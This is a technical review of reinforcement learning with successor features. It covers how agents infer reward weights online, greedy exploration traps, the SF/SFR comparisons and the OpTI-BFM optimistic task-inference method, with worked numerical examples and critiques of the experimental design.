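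An agent can keep errors in ŵ out of its policy library by not adding new policies. The 2018 algorithm has a setting in which the agent learns only ŵ on a new task and uses its existing policies. Behaviour foundation models avoid the problem through their training. As Tu and colleagues describe it, the system samples task vectors at random and trains a policy for the reward each vector defines, so the vector is correct by construction. An error in a task vector inferred later can make the system retrieve the wrong policy, but it does not change the stored forecasts.

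### Collecting the data

An overestimated weight tends to correct itself. If the weight on blue objects is too high, the agent collects them and receives less reward than predicted, which lowers the weight. An underestimated weight can persist because the agent may avoid the objects whose rewards would correct it.

Suppose the true weights in the colour-and-shape environment are 0.2 for orange, −0.4 for blue, −0.8 for box and 0.7 for triangle. The agent starts with weights of zero and has met only orange boxes and blue triangles. Once the online rule settles, it has divided each object's reward evenly between its colour and shape, giving −0.3 each for orange and box and 0.15 each for blue and triangle.

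| Object | True reward | Predicted reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange box | −0.6 | −0.6 | Avoids it |
| Blue triangle | 0.3 | 0.3 | Collects it |
| Orange triangle | 0.9 | −0.15 | Avoids it |
| Blue box | −1.2 | −0.15 | Avoids it |

The agent keeps collecting blue triangles and avoids orange ones, which are worth three times as much. Blue triangles are worth exactly what it predicts, so collecting more of them will not correct its prediction for orange ones. If that prediction had been slightly above zero, the agent would have had a reason to pick up an orange triangle and would have discovered the mistake.

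Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analysed this trap in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. Their greedy agent fits a reward function to its data by least squares and always chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. They call an alternative reward function a decoy if it gives the correct reward for the option it rates highest, but another option is truly better. If a decoy exists, an agent that starts with one noisy sample of each option has some chance of choosing the decoy's option forever. Otherwise, the agent's total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

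Greedy agents can fail in this way in almost all bandit problems with linear rewards, although Slivkins and colleagues note that the probability of getting stuck may be very small. With linear rewards, a greedy agent does succeed if its circumstances vary enough from one choice to the next. A successor-feature agent gets some of this variety by moving around. Policy A mostly collects orange objects but also a few blue ones, so an agent that follows A will gradually correct its blue weight.

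The four-room agent's random actions help less the farther the neglected object is from its usual path. With four possible moves and a 0.15 chance of acting at random, the agent makes any particular random move with probability 0.0375. If an object is one move off the path, the agent has about a 1 in 27 chance of stepping onto it each time it passes. If the object is three moves away and the agent turns back whenever it acts on its estimates, the chance is about 1 in 19,000. A single pickup may also not be enough to correct the estimate's sign. With a learning rate of 0.05, an agent that estimates the value of blue objects at −0.1 when they are worth 0.4 needs five pickups before its estimate becomes positive.

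Rupf and colleagues warn that an agent inferring its task online could fail to gather informative data and converge to a suboptimal solution. Their remedy is optimism. The agent scores each policy by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and follows the policy with the highest score:

ψᵀŵ + β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Here V is the ridge-regression matrix, and β sets the size of the bonus. For a single pickup after 20 orange boxes and 20 blue triangles, with λ = 1 and β = 1, a blue triangle scores about 0.51 and an orange one 0.87, so the agent tries the orange triangle. A blue box also scores 0.87, so the agent may try that first and lose 1.2 in reward before it finds the better object.

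Rupf and colleagues prove that, if the successor features are exact and the rewards are linear apart from random noise, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero for a version of their method that updates its choice once per episode. They also compared the data that different agents collected by fitting task vectors to each agent's first steps. Data from the optimistic agent and from a novelty-seeking agent led to better policies than data from an agent that followed randomly chosen policies. This shows that the way an agent explores affects the weights it learns, but they did not measure in this test how often a greedy agent gets stuck.

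### Which errors outlast the task

Errors in the weights of features the agent keeps encountering shrink with each new reward. Its behaviour can recover before those weights are fully accurate, because they only need to be accurate enough to rank the policies correctly. If the agent underestimates the weight of a feature it avoids, the error may last until the task ends. The four-room agent then resets its weights, so the error does not carry over directly into its next estimate.

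An agent that isn't told when the reward changes cannot rely on a reset. Rupf and colleagues tested this with a simulated walker whose target speed began to change partway through an episode of 30,000 steps. The version that weighted all its data equally settled on the original reward during the first 10,000 steps and then struggled to adapt. Giving less weight to old data helped the agent follow the new target, but discounting old data too heavily left it uncertain for too long, and it could settle on poor behaviour.

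Errors last longer in the library of policies, because nothing corrects a stored ŵ_c once its task is over. Stored weights can also affect which policies the agent keeps. For agents with limited memory, Barreto and colleagues suggest replacing the stored policy whose weights are closest to those of the current task. An error in either set of weights could make two different tasks look alike, and the agent would then discard a policy it still needed and have to learn it again.

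## Does an agent that learns the reward transfer as well as one that is told it?

In most of Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's direct comparisons, agents that learned the reward function transferred less well than agents that were given it. In the object-collecting rooms, agents that learned the function earned less reward than matching agents that received it in advance, but still more than an agent that started every task from scratch. Learning the function reduced performance more in the second environment, a driving task. The best agent there did better than the from-scratch agent when given the true reward function, but worse when it had to estimate the function.

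The study, published in final form in 2023, tests both learned and given rewards with each of two methods for predicting future features. The second method is the researchers' own, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing how it works.

### Forecasting whole events instead of separate features

The study labels ordinary successor features SF. The authors' method, successor feature representations (SFR), instead forecasts the discounted frequency of each complete feature vector:

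ξ(s, a, φ) = Σₖ γᵏ P(the features k steps ahead are φ)

With R(φ) as the reward for each vector, the value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = Σ_φ R(φ) ξ(s, a, φ)

The table applies this to one policy in the colour-and-shape rooms. The forecasts are invented, and the rewards come from weights of 0.9 for orange, −0.5 for blue, −0.3 for box, 0.1 for triangle and 1 for the goal. The table omits empty steps, which earn nothing.

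| Event | Forecast ξ | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange box | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Orange triangle | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Blue box | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
| Blue triangle | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Goal | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The products add up to 1.04. An SF agent would store the same policy as 1.2 orange objects, 0.8 blue ones, 1.1 boxes, 0.9 triangles and 0.6 goals. Multiplying these by the weights and adding the results also gives 1.04. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that the two methods always agree when the reward is linear in the features. When it isn't linear, the methods differ. For example, if only the reward for orange boxes dropped to −1, the SFR agent would change one entry in the reward column and get −0.24, but no set of weights on colours and shapes could reproduce the new rewards.

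SFR learns its forecasts much as SF does. After each step, the target for the vector that occurred is 1 plus the discounted forecast from the next state, and the target for every other vector is just the discounted forecast. The agent treats negative forecasts as zero when it computes values, because an event cannot occur a negative number of times.

Two agents with the same linear reward model would therefore behave identically if their forecasts were perfect. In practice the forecasts are approximate, and SFR earned more reward than SF even when rewards were linear. The SFR paper notes that the two methods represent and learn the same values differently. Clipping may also contribute, because SFR clips negative forecasts and the SF pseudocode does not, although SF's totals cannot be negative in the object rooms either.

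The agents' names combine the forecasting method with what the agent has to learn:

| Agent | What it forecasts | Reward | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Action values only | No separate reward model | Not used |
| SF | A total for each feature | Given | Given |
| SF-R | A total for each feature | Learned | Given |
| SF-4, SF-8 | A total for each feature | Learned | Learned, four or eight of them |
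| SFR | The frequency of each feature vector | Given | Given |
| SFR-R | The frequency of each feature vector | Learned | Given |

Q is ordinary Q-learning, which resets its action values at the start of each task and so transfers nothing. Comparing SF with SF-R, and SFR with SFR-R, isolates the loss in performance from learning the reward.

### How the comparison worked

Three experiments took place in the object rooms. One used the original environment of Barreto and colleagues, with orange, blue and pink objects and a reward weight for each colour. The other two used the colour-and-shape version, one with linear rewards and one with a separate random reward for each of the four kinds of object.

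Each agent trained on 300 tasks of 20,000 steps each, 6 million steps in total, and received a signal whenever the task changed. The experiment was repeated ten times with different random seeds. Tasks differed between repetitions, but all agents faced the same tasks within each one, so none had an easier set of rewards.

The main outcome was the total return over all 300 tasks, which does not separate the reward an agent missed while estimating the weights from any damage that lasted after the estimate settled.

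### What happened in the object rooms

In all three experiments, SF earned more than SF-R and SFR earned more than SFR-R, with p < 0.001 each time. Every agent that used successor features, including those that learned the reward, earned more than Q-learning.

| Experiment | SF against SF-R | SFR against SFR-R | Which of the four beat Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours, linear rewards | SF higher, p < 0.001 | SFR higher, p < 0.001 | All |
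| Colour and shape, linear rewards | SF higher, p < 0.001 | SFR higher, p < 0.001 | All |
| Colour and shape, a separate reward for each kind | SF higher, p < 0.001 | SFR higher, p < 0.001 | All |

The p-values come from the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the results. Ten runs of each agent give 100 pairings of an SF run with an SF-R run, and the test counts how many each agent wins. Under the normal approximation, p falls below 0.001 only if one agent wins at least 95 of them. Agents given the reward therefore outperformed agents that learned it in almost every pairing.

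That shows how consistent the advantage was, but not how large it was in reward. If total returns are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, winning 95 of 100 pairings corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations. The gap could still be a small share of the total return if returns varied little between runs.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap between the agents reflects more than a brief delay at the start of each task. Barreto and colleagues' agent needed about 200 steps to fit its weights. An agent that earned nothing during those steps and then matched the other agent exactly would lose 1 per cent of its return. But each repetition has its own random tasks, some far more rewarding than others. If returns on single tasks had a standard deviation of half their mean, the total over 300 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 3 per cent between repetitions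 (0.5/√300), and a gap of 2.3 standard deviations would be nearly 7 per cent. That spread is an assumption, and the true variation could be smaller, but the standard deviation of the total would have to be about 0.4 per cent for a 1 per cent loss to produce the same separation.

Agents that also had to learn their features did even worse. In the three-colour rooms, they ranked below all other successor-feature agents but clearly above Q-learning.

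### The slow start

Over roughly the first 70 tasks of the three-colour experiment, SF-R improved much more slowly than the SFR agents with learned rewards. By the end, SFR-R was only slightly ahead. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda attribute the slow start to errors in the fitted weights, especially at the beginning of each new task.

Weight errors can't fully explain the difference between SF-R and SFR-R. For linear rewards, both agents fit their weights with the same rule and discard them when a new task begins, so the difference must involve their forecasts. SFR also learned faster than SF when both had the true weights, so some of SF-R's slow start may be unrelated to learning the reward.

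The agent resets its weights for every task, so it has to estimate them from scratch in task 200 just as it did in task 2. Over the first 70 tasks, the library of stored policies and the accuracy of their forecasts change instead. Unsettled weights make the training targets for ψ inconsistent, which plausibly does the most harm while the forecasts are still poorly trained. Later, the agent starts each task from a copy of well-trained forecasts, so a short period of bad weights would affect them less.

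The experiment doesn't test this account directly. An agent given the reward uses accurate weights both to choose actions and to train its forecasts, while an agent that learns the reward uses estimates for both. Comparing their returns therefore measures only the combined loss in return from the two uses of estimated weights.

### The driving task

In the second environment, the agent moves like a car on a square map whose edges wrap around, so if it leaves on the left it reappears on the right. At each step it drives straight or turns left or right. The three features are the agent's distances from three fixed markers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each agent worked through 40 tasks of 1,000 episodes, with 200 steps per episode, and the experiment again had ten repetitions.

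Every task rewards the agent for keeping particular distances from the markers. Each marker's reward peaks at one or two randomly chosen distances and falls off on either side in a bell curve. For a curve of medium width, moving 0.1 away from the preferred distance cuts that marker's reward to about a sixth of its peak. A linear model can't represent such a peak because its predicted reward can only rise or fall steadily with distance, so the agent will tend to drive as close to a marker or as far from it as possible.

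CSFR, the version of SFR for continuous features, gets around this by dividing each distance into 11 bins. It forecasts how often the agent will be in each bin and multiplies those forecasts by the rewards at the bin centres. It can add the results for the three markers because the reward is a sum of three separate terms.

CSFR earned more than Q-learning when it was given the reward, but less when it had to learn the reward (CSFR-R). This failure was more serious than any in the object rooms, because Q-learning, which started from scratch and learned directly from its rewards, did better than an agent that reused old policies with a poor estimate of the reward. SF and SF-R also earned less than Q-learning.

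A simple delay is an unlikely cause, because each driving task lasts 200,000 steps, ten times as long as a task in the object rooms, which gives an agent far more time to recover from a bad start. Q-learning also has ten times as long to learn each task, which reduces the advantage of transfer. A linear model gains little from the extra time, because more data will not remove the error caused by the model's form.

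SF could not use the true reward function, so it was given linear weights fitted before each task, using 10,000 rounds of training on 50 random positions each. That is 500,000 labelled positions, two and a half times the number of steps in the task, and SF still finished below Q-learning. SF also received fitted weights in the non-linear object experiment. In both experiments, SF used a linear approximation of the reward made before the task, while SF-R used one made during it. Only the experiments with linear rewards compare true weights with learned ones for SF.

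### When a poor reward model hides a better algorithm

In the driving task, SF-R and CSFR-R did not differ significantly (p = 0.623, which corresponds to one agent winning only 57 of the 100 pairings). When the reward was given instead of learned, one of these two forecasting methods did better than Q-learning and the other did worse.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda attribute the narrower gap to the poor quality of the learned reward models, and they describe a similar narrowing in the object rooms with non-linear rewards. SFR leads SF by a wide margin when the reward is given and by a narrow one when it is learned, so SFR must have lost more than SF from having to learn the reward. SFR's advantage is that it can use rewards that a linear model cannot express, and it loses that advantage when its estimate of the reward is poor.

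The interpretation of this result depends on the type of reward model used, which the paper describes in two different ways. The main text gives SFR-R a linear reward model, but the appendix says it used a small neural network for non-linear rewards. If CSFR-R used a linear model in the driving task, the paper's proof predicts a tie with SF-R, apart from the effects of dividing distances into bins and of imperfect forecasts. The tie would then be weak evidence about how hard non-linear rewards are to learn. If CSFR-R used a network, the model could fit a peaked reward, and the poor result would suggest that it was hard to train on the rewards the agent happened to encounter. A separate test in the paper varies how non-linear the rewards are, but it compares agents that are given the rewards.

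SF and SF-R differed in the driving task at p = 0.021, which corresponds to one of them winning 81 pairings. The p-value does not identify the winner. It is also weak evidence of any difference, because the environment was used to compare eight agents, which makes 28 pairs, and one or two of those would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if all eight agents were equally good. Both SF and SF-R did worse than an agent that transferred nothing.

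### How well the design supports the result

Each agent was tested with several learning rates, and the reported results are for the combination with the highest average return. In the object rooms, SF and SFR each had three settings, while SF-R and SFR-R each had nine because the reward model's learning rate also varied. In the driving task, the numbers were four and twelve. Choosing the best of nine results gives an agent more chances to benefit from luck than choosing the best of three, particularly when the same ten runs are used to choose the setting and to compare the agents. This favours the agents with learned rewards. They still did worse in the object rooms, so the difference in tuning cannot explain that result.

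The Mann–Whitney test is also conservative here, because it treats the agents' runs as independent even though all agents faced the same tasks within a repetition. A paired test would compare SF with SF-R on the same 300 tasks, which would remove the variation caused by some repetitions having more generous rewards and make small differences easier to detect. The results in the object rooms are clear without a paired test, but the tie between SF-R and CSFR-R is weaker evidence of equal performance than it would be with one.

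The pseudocode also handles given rewards differently for SFR and SF. For SFR, it updates the reward model only if the agent did not receive one. For SF, it checks at the start of the task whether the weights were provided, but then updates them after every step either way. This would make no difference in the experiments with linear rewards, because the given weights predict every reward exactly and an error of zero leaves them unchanged. In the non-linear experiments, the updates would gradually replace the weights fitted in advance with weights fitted to the agent's own experience, making SF more like SF-R.

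The tuning figures suggest that SF did not update its weights. Updating them would have required a second learning rate, and testing three values of each rate would have given nine combinations, but the paper lists only three for SF. The released code would settle the matter. Until someone checks it, the comparisons of SF with SF-R under linear rewards are safer to rely on.

A more basic limitation is that SF-R learned its weights only with the online rule. At the learning rates used in the three-colour rooms, this rule would need between 15 and 45 pickups of a colour to remove 90 per cent of the error in its weight, whereas least squares would need only one. The experiment therefore measures how much performance an agent loses by learning the reward with a slow rule. An agent with a faster method might lose less, but it would still have to find each kind of object before it could know its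 reward.

### Evidence from other experiments

In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) describe conditions under which a new task reduces to linear regression. Their article for general readers illustrates what the agent can do once it has the weights.

In that illustration, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid containing ten objects, each either coffee or food. Whenever it picks one up, another appears at a random location. The agent had learned one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food. Barreto and colleagues then gave it new preferences, such as seeking coffee while avoiding food. It performed well from the first step, even though it had never learned to avoid anything, and its performance then stayed level. Q-learning started far behind but eventually overtook it.

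The agent with a given reward has all of its advantage over Q-learning early, when an agent with a learned reward has its worst estimates. Its performance then stayed level and fell short of what Q-learning finally achieved, even though it had the exact reward weights, because it was choosing between two fixed policies. Further training of those policies could have closed the gap, but better weights could not.

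*Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps* (Madarasz, 2019) used both given and learned rewards, but in different environments. Its method, the Bayesian Successor Representation (BSR), keeps several sets of forecasts and infers from recent rewards which set suits the current task. In the first experiment, agents searched a maze for a goal. The start and goal moved every 20 trials, and the agents received the new reward function each time. BSR needed fewer steps in total than either an agent with a single set of forecasts or one that used generalized policy improvement (GPI).

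In the second experiment, the agents estimated the reward weights by regression on the rewards they received. Madarasz also added puddles that carried a penalty of 1 and stopped signalling reward changes to every agent except the GPI agent. BSR again did best, but the agents now needed a lot of random exploration. When the reward was given, BSR had performed best with no random actions, although its rivals had already benefited from some.

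An agent that doesn't know where the goal has moved has to search for it, so the need for exploration fits the idea that having to learn the reward makes transfer harder. The experiment can't show how much harder, because the puddles and the unannounced changes also made the task more difficult. Madarasz notes that negative rewards can themselves keep agents from exploring properly.

In a smaller comparison within the second experiment, Madarasz raised the agent's reward weights by a constant amount before each episode, without changing the true rewards. This made places the agent had not visited recently look more attractive. It strongly improved the performance of both the agent with a single set of forecasts and one that switched between several sets at random. BSR also improved strongly when Madarasz combined the constant with a second adjustment, based on where rewards had usually appeared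 in similar tasks. Because the agents had to discover the rewards for themselves, deliberately optimistic weights worked better than the weights that best fitted their past experience.

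## How much experience does it take to identify a new reward?

In the four-room experiment of Barreto and colleagues, the agent had a good approximation of a new task's reward after 200 of the task's 20,000 steps. Later systems with more features have needed up to several thousand steps, even with faster ways of fitting the reward weights. An agent needs more steps when there are more unknown weights or the rewards are noisier, and it may need many more when the informative states are hard to reach.

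### Why 200 steps were enough in the four rooms

The four-room tasks have four unknown weights, three for the object classes and one for the goal. A detector identifies which object the agent is touching, each class gives the same reward every time, and a signal marks the start of each new task. Least squares would determine all the weights from one pickup from each class and one visit to the goal.

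The agent used the slower online rule, so its approximation was probably not exact. It moves about 0.05 units per step in a 1-by-1 square. If a trip from the start to the goal takes 40 steps, the agent can make five trips in 200 steps and pick up at most 20 objects from a class with four objects. Those pickups would remove 64 per cent of the error in the class's weight at a learning rate of 0.05, and 88 per cent at 0.1. Barreto and colleagues based their remark on plots of the learned functions for three randomly chosen tasks and gave no error figure. Such plots can look right even if the weights are still too small, as long as good and bad objects have the right signs.

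The small number of features helped too. When Barreto and colleagues added 15 worthless objects in six new classes, which raised the number of features from four to ten, the agent collected less reward. Their test does not show whether this was because the agent learned the weights more slowly, learned the successor features more slowly, or both.

### Labelling states in advance

Behaviour foundation models usually have many more features, 50 in the main experiments of Rupf and colleagues. Researchers usually fit the task vector to states that already have reward labels, which avoids the search for rewards. The number of labelled states, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as small, is small only compared with the pretraining data. Rupf and colleagues used the customary 50,000 labelled states, drawn from a dataset of 10 million transitions.

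If rewards were exactly linear in the features and free of noise, 50 states with linearly independent features would determine 50 weights. Researchers customarily use a thousand times as many labeled states, partly because real rewards rarely fit the features exactly. The best-fitting weights then depend on which states are sampled, and a large sample represents the dataset better. In a simulator, a program can also compute the extra labels with almost no effort.

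Outside a simulator, reward labels may be difficult or impossible to get in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives direct human feedback and electricity prices as examples of rewards that an agent can observe only by acting.

### How OpTI-BFM searches for the task

Rupf and colleagues introduced OpTI-BFM, short for optimistic task inference for behaviour foundation models, in October 2025. The pretrained policies and their successor features stay fixed, and the agent changes only the task vector. At every step, it does the following:

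1. It computes the ridge estimate ŵ from all the rewards it has received, using the matrix V to record which features it has met.
2. It forms a confidence ellipsoid around ŵ, a region that should contain the true weights with high probability. The region consists of every w for which (w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ) ≤ β².
3. It looks for the policy that would earn the most if the true weights were the most favourable ones in the ellipsoid.
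4. It takes one action from that policy, observes the reward and updates ŵ and V.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the agent has a lot of data and wide elsewhere. With one-hot features, its half-width for a single weight is β/√(λ + n) after n observations of that feature. If λ and β are both 1, the half-width is 1 at the start, 0.5 after three observations and 0.1 after 99.

For a policy with successor features ψ, the most favourable weights give a value of ψᵀŵ + β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which is the optimistic score introduced earlier. Because the bonus depends on ψ, a policy can receive it for reaching unfamiliar features many steps later.

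In the rooms example, policy A mostly collects orange objects and policy B mostly blue ones. Suppose the agent has picked up 24 orange objects and no blue ones, and has reached the goal eight times. The true weights are again 0.5 for orange, 0.4 for blue and 1 for the goal, with λ = β = 1 and no noise. In the table, the orange and goal counts stay fixed as the agent picks up blue objects.

| Blue objects picked up | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Optimistic score of A | Optimistic score of B | Choice |
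|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.63 | B |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 2.16 | 2.29 | B |
| 7 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 2.15 | 2.13 | A |

A greedy agent would follow A throughout, which is the right choice because A's true value is 1.80 and B's is 1.62. The optimistic agent gives up some reward to test B and returns to A after the seventh blue object. If blue objects had been worth 0.8, B would have been the better policy, and the same test would have revealed it.

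The agent cannot solve step 3 exactly, because a neural network computes ψ. Instead, it draws 128 candidate task vectors from an ellipsoid twice as wide as the one in step 2 and scores each one. On one graphics card, this raised the time per step from 0.77 to 3.57 milliseconds.

A simpler variant uses Thompson sampling. The agent draws one task vector from a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance V⁻¹, then follows the matching policy. The draws vary most in directions where the agent has little data, so it still explores, but without a search.

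### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret is the discounted return that an agent with the right task vector would have earned, minus what the searching agent earned, summed over n episodes. Rupf and colleagues prove that OpTI-BFM's expected regret grows no faster than d√n, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The average regret per episode is therefore at most of order d/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes, as does keeping it the same with twice as many features.

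The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The successor features are exact, and each policy is the best one for its own task vector.
- The reward is linear in the features, apart from independent noise with mean zero.
- The agent finds the true maximum in step 3.
- The feature vectors and the true weights have bounded length.

The theorem also covers only the variant that chooses a task vector once per episode. The experiments violate the first two assumptions and only approximate the third, by drawing 128 candidates. Rupf and colleagues derive a weaker bound for imperfect successor features or rewards, but it contains terms that grow at least in proportion to n, so it does not guarantee that the average loss shrinks towards zero.

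Even if all its assumptions held, the bound would not predict how fast the agents learned. Over the first five episodes, d/√n falls by only 55 per cent, but the agents in the experiments matched their baseline in that time.

OpTI-BFM is this fast partly because it uses the reward from every step. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so five episodes give it 5,000 equations for 50 unknown weights. An agent that saw only the total return of each episode would have five equations. Rupf and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, estimates from single rewards are at least as precise as estimates from episode returns.

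### Five episodes with simulated robots

Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies called Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with four tasks each. They pretrained the model with three random seeds. The baseline, which they call the Oracle, received a task vector fitted to 50,000 labelled states.

OpTI-BFM matched the Oracle on all the tasks within five episodes, using 5,000 steps and 5,000 reward labels, a tenth as many labels as the baseline. Both agents choose from the same pretrained policies, so matching the Oracle does not guarantee optimal behaviour. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, earlier models of this type were about 80 per cent as good on unseen tasks as leading methods trained to convergence on each task.

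The Thompson-sampling variant did clearly worse on Cheetah. LoLA, which searches over task vectors without using the link between features and rewards, improved more slowly than OpTI-BFM.

It is less clear how much the optimism itself contributed. Rupf and colleagues tried β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and found the method very robust to the choice. With β = 0.001, the bonus almost disappears and the agent is close to greedy once it has some data. Locomotion tasks of this kind may need little deliberate exploration, because even a poor policy often receives informative rewards.

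Data quality did affect how much experience was needed. In the comparison of data sources described earlier, both versions of OpTI-BFM tended to need fewer steps than the novelty-seeking agent, which explored without regard to reward. Rupf and colleagues attribute this advantage to task awareness, since their agents spend more time on behaviour that might earn reward.

Updating the task vector after every step also helped. It lets the agent abandon a bad policy in the middle of an episode. The variant that kept one task vector for a whole episode, which the theorem covers, improved more slowly but eventually reached the same performance.

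If some labelled states are available, the agent can add them to V and ŵ before it acts. In tests with states drawn at random from the pretraining data, its initial performance rose quickly with the number of labels.

### When rewards are costly, noisy or rare

So far, the agent has received a reward label automatically at every step. If a person has to provide the labels, the agent can reduce that person's work by asking only when a label would be informative. Rupf and colleagues measure the information in a step by log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), which reflects how much the ellipsoid would shrink, and their agent requests a label only if this exceeds a threshold. With one-hot features, λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the agent would stop asking about a feature after nine labels.

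In easier tasks, this rule matched the performance of the main method with less than a tenth of the labels. A higher threshold saves more labels, but the agent then takes more steps to collect a given number of them. The best threshold therefore depends on whether labels or steps are harder to obtain.

Noise in the rewards increases the experience needed to identify them. When Rupf and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to rewards between −1 and 1, learning remained slow even after they adjusted β. The average of n such rewards has a standard error of 10/√n, so estimating a single weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 observations, compared with nine when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

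Rare rewards create a different problem, because the agent may receive thousands of zeros before it learns anything about where the reward is. Rupf and colleagues tested this with a four-legged robot in a maze that received a reward of 1 for each step it spent in one cell. In one task, the robot explored the whole maze before settling in the rewarded cell, and it came close to the Oracle's performance within a handful of episodes. However, the researchers had enlarged the rewarded area to fill the cell because reaching the original target exactly would have been difficult during online learning.

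### When the reward changes

An agent that receives no signal when the reward changes has to forget its old data gradually. Rupf and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, in which a walker's target speed began to change, by multiplying the weight of each observation by a factor ρ after every step.

If ρ is below 1, the total weight of the data cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.999, the agent has at most 1,000 steps' worth of evidence however long it acts, or about 20 steps for each of 50 feature weights. With ρ = 0.99, it has at most 100 steps' worth, or about two per weight, which explains why forgetting too quickly harmed the walker.

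The best ρ depends on how often the reward changes and how noisy it is, which the agent may not know. An agent that receives a signal when the reward changes must do a full new search each time, but can then use all its data. Without the signal, the agent is at a constant disadvantage because it never becomes as certain as its experience would otherwise allow.

### Online transfer in a small grid

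Bagot and colleagues developed a rule almost identical to that of OpTI-BFM and tested it in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. In one version, each feature marks a 3 × 3 block of cells, and in the other, the features are Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are smooth patterns across the grid. They made the rewards linear in the features and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Across ten random tasks, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 observations. Labelling every state in the grid would have taken 81 labels. Online search therefore saved no labels here, although it could work where nobody can label states in advance.

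These numbers are plausible given the noise. Labeling each cell once gives nine observations per block, and averaging them leaves a standard error of 0.1. Spreading 100 to 150 observations evenly over the blocks would reduce the error to between 0.09 and 0.07. The timing also partly reflects the exploration schedule that Bagot and colleagues chose after some tuning. They kept the exploration setting at its full value for the first 50 steps, then lowered it gradually to zero by step 150.

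The agent was also tested without any reward. Measured by its own features, it explored about as fast as an agent programmed to visit every state, or faster. However, it did not reach every state, because entering a block anywhere activates that block's feature, so the agent has no reason to visit the corners. If a reward were hidden in one corner cell, the agent could become confident about the block without ever seeing the reward.

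### Comparing task inference with meta-learning

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared online task inference with meta-reinforcement learning. A meta-learning agent trains on many tasks with rewards until it can adapt to a new task from a few episodes. It learns from this training what kinds of reward to expect, which can shorten its search for the new task's reward.

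The first test used a 9 × 9 grid in which each cell had its own random reward, so there were 81 values to find. Each agent had six episodes of 80 steps, or 480 steps in total. When the layout stayed fixed, the behaviour foundation model adapted to new rewards, but its performance had barely levelled off by the end. The meta-learning agent needed to train on many reward functions before it could handle unfamiliar ones.

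Grigsby and colleagues then built MetaBFM, a hybrid that can either follow rewards as it learned to in training or infer a task vector. They tested it in a navigation task with a hidden goal and hidden wind. During training, the agent had three episodes per task and never saw goals in one quarter of the circle. When the goal lay in that quarter, task inference clearly outperformed the meta-learning agent, but it was still improving after 20 episodes of up to 75 steps each. For goals like those in training, MetaBFM could use its learned reward-following behaviour and nearly matched the meta-learning agent.

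A test with 10,000 variations of a walking body showed a similar trade-off. The agents trained only on a reward for walking forwards, with two episodes per body. On that reward, task inference performed noticeably worse than the behaviour learned in training. When the reward changed to crouching or walking backwards, the meta-learning agent failed to adapt, while task inference kept improving well beyond two episodes. Experience with similar rewards therefore saved time on familiar tasks but did not help with these new ones.

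Longer searches sometimes gave better results. Grigsby and colleagues varied how random Thompson sampling was on 45 training tasks for a robot arm. With little randomness, the agent settled on a task vector early and stopped improving. With more randomness, it did worse in the second episode but improved steadily through 25 episodes, or 6,250 steps.

On five held-out tasks for the same arm, success stayed near zero at every setting. But the model could learn to reach hidden targets in all 50 environments when the targets lay in areas it had visited while exploring. It probably had no suitable policy for the five held-out tasks, in which case even perfect weights would not have helped. These results come from a single training run.

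OpTI-BFM may not always match its baseline. On standard simulated control tasks, Grigsby and colleagues found that the same pretrained model did slightly worse with online inference than with labelled data. They used Thompson sampling, the variant that had fallen behind on Cheetah, although it had performed similarly to the optimistic rule in their preliminary tests.

### The return lost while searching

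Even an agent that estimates the reward quickly can lose much of its return if the task is short. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the agent earns a fraction f of its eventual reward per step during the first m steps and the full amount afterwards. It loses a share (1 − f)m/T of the possible return. The table shows this share for f = 0, when the agent earns nothing until its estimate is good. The search times come from three of the experiments, but the task lengths are hypothetical.

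| Experiment | Steps until the estimate is good | Loss in 1,000 steps | Loss in 20,000 steps | Loss in 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 200 | 20% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Grid with nine features | 150 | 15% | 0.75% | 0.015% |
| OpTI-BFM on simulated robots | 5,000 | 100% | 25% | 0.5% |

The actual loss is usually smaller than the figures in the table because most agents earn some reward while they search. For example, if OpTI-BFM's reward rose steadily from zero over its first 5,000 steps, the loss in a 20,000-step task would be 12.5 per cent. The loss can be larger than the table shows if the agent has to collect harmful objects to learn that they are harmful.

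The length of the task also affects how much exploration is worthwhile. If testing an unfamiliar policy reduces reward by 20 units and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an improvement of 0.1 per step, the expected gain is 0.01 per step, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 2,000 steps remain. With a fixed β, OpTI-BFM does not account for the remaining time, so it would explore as much at the start of a short task as at the start of a long one.

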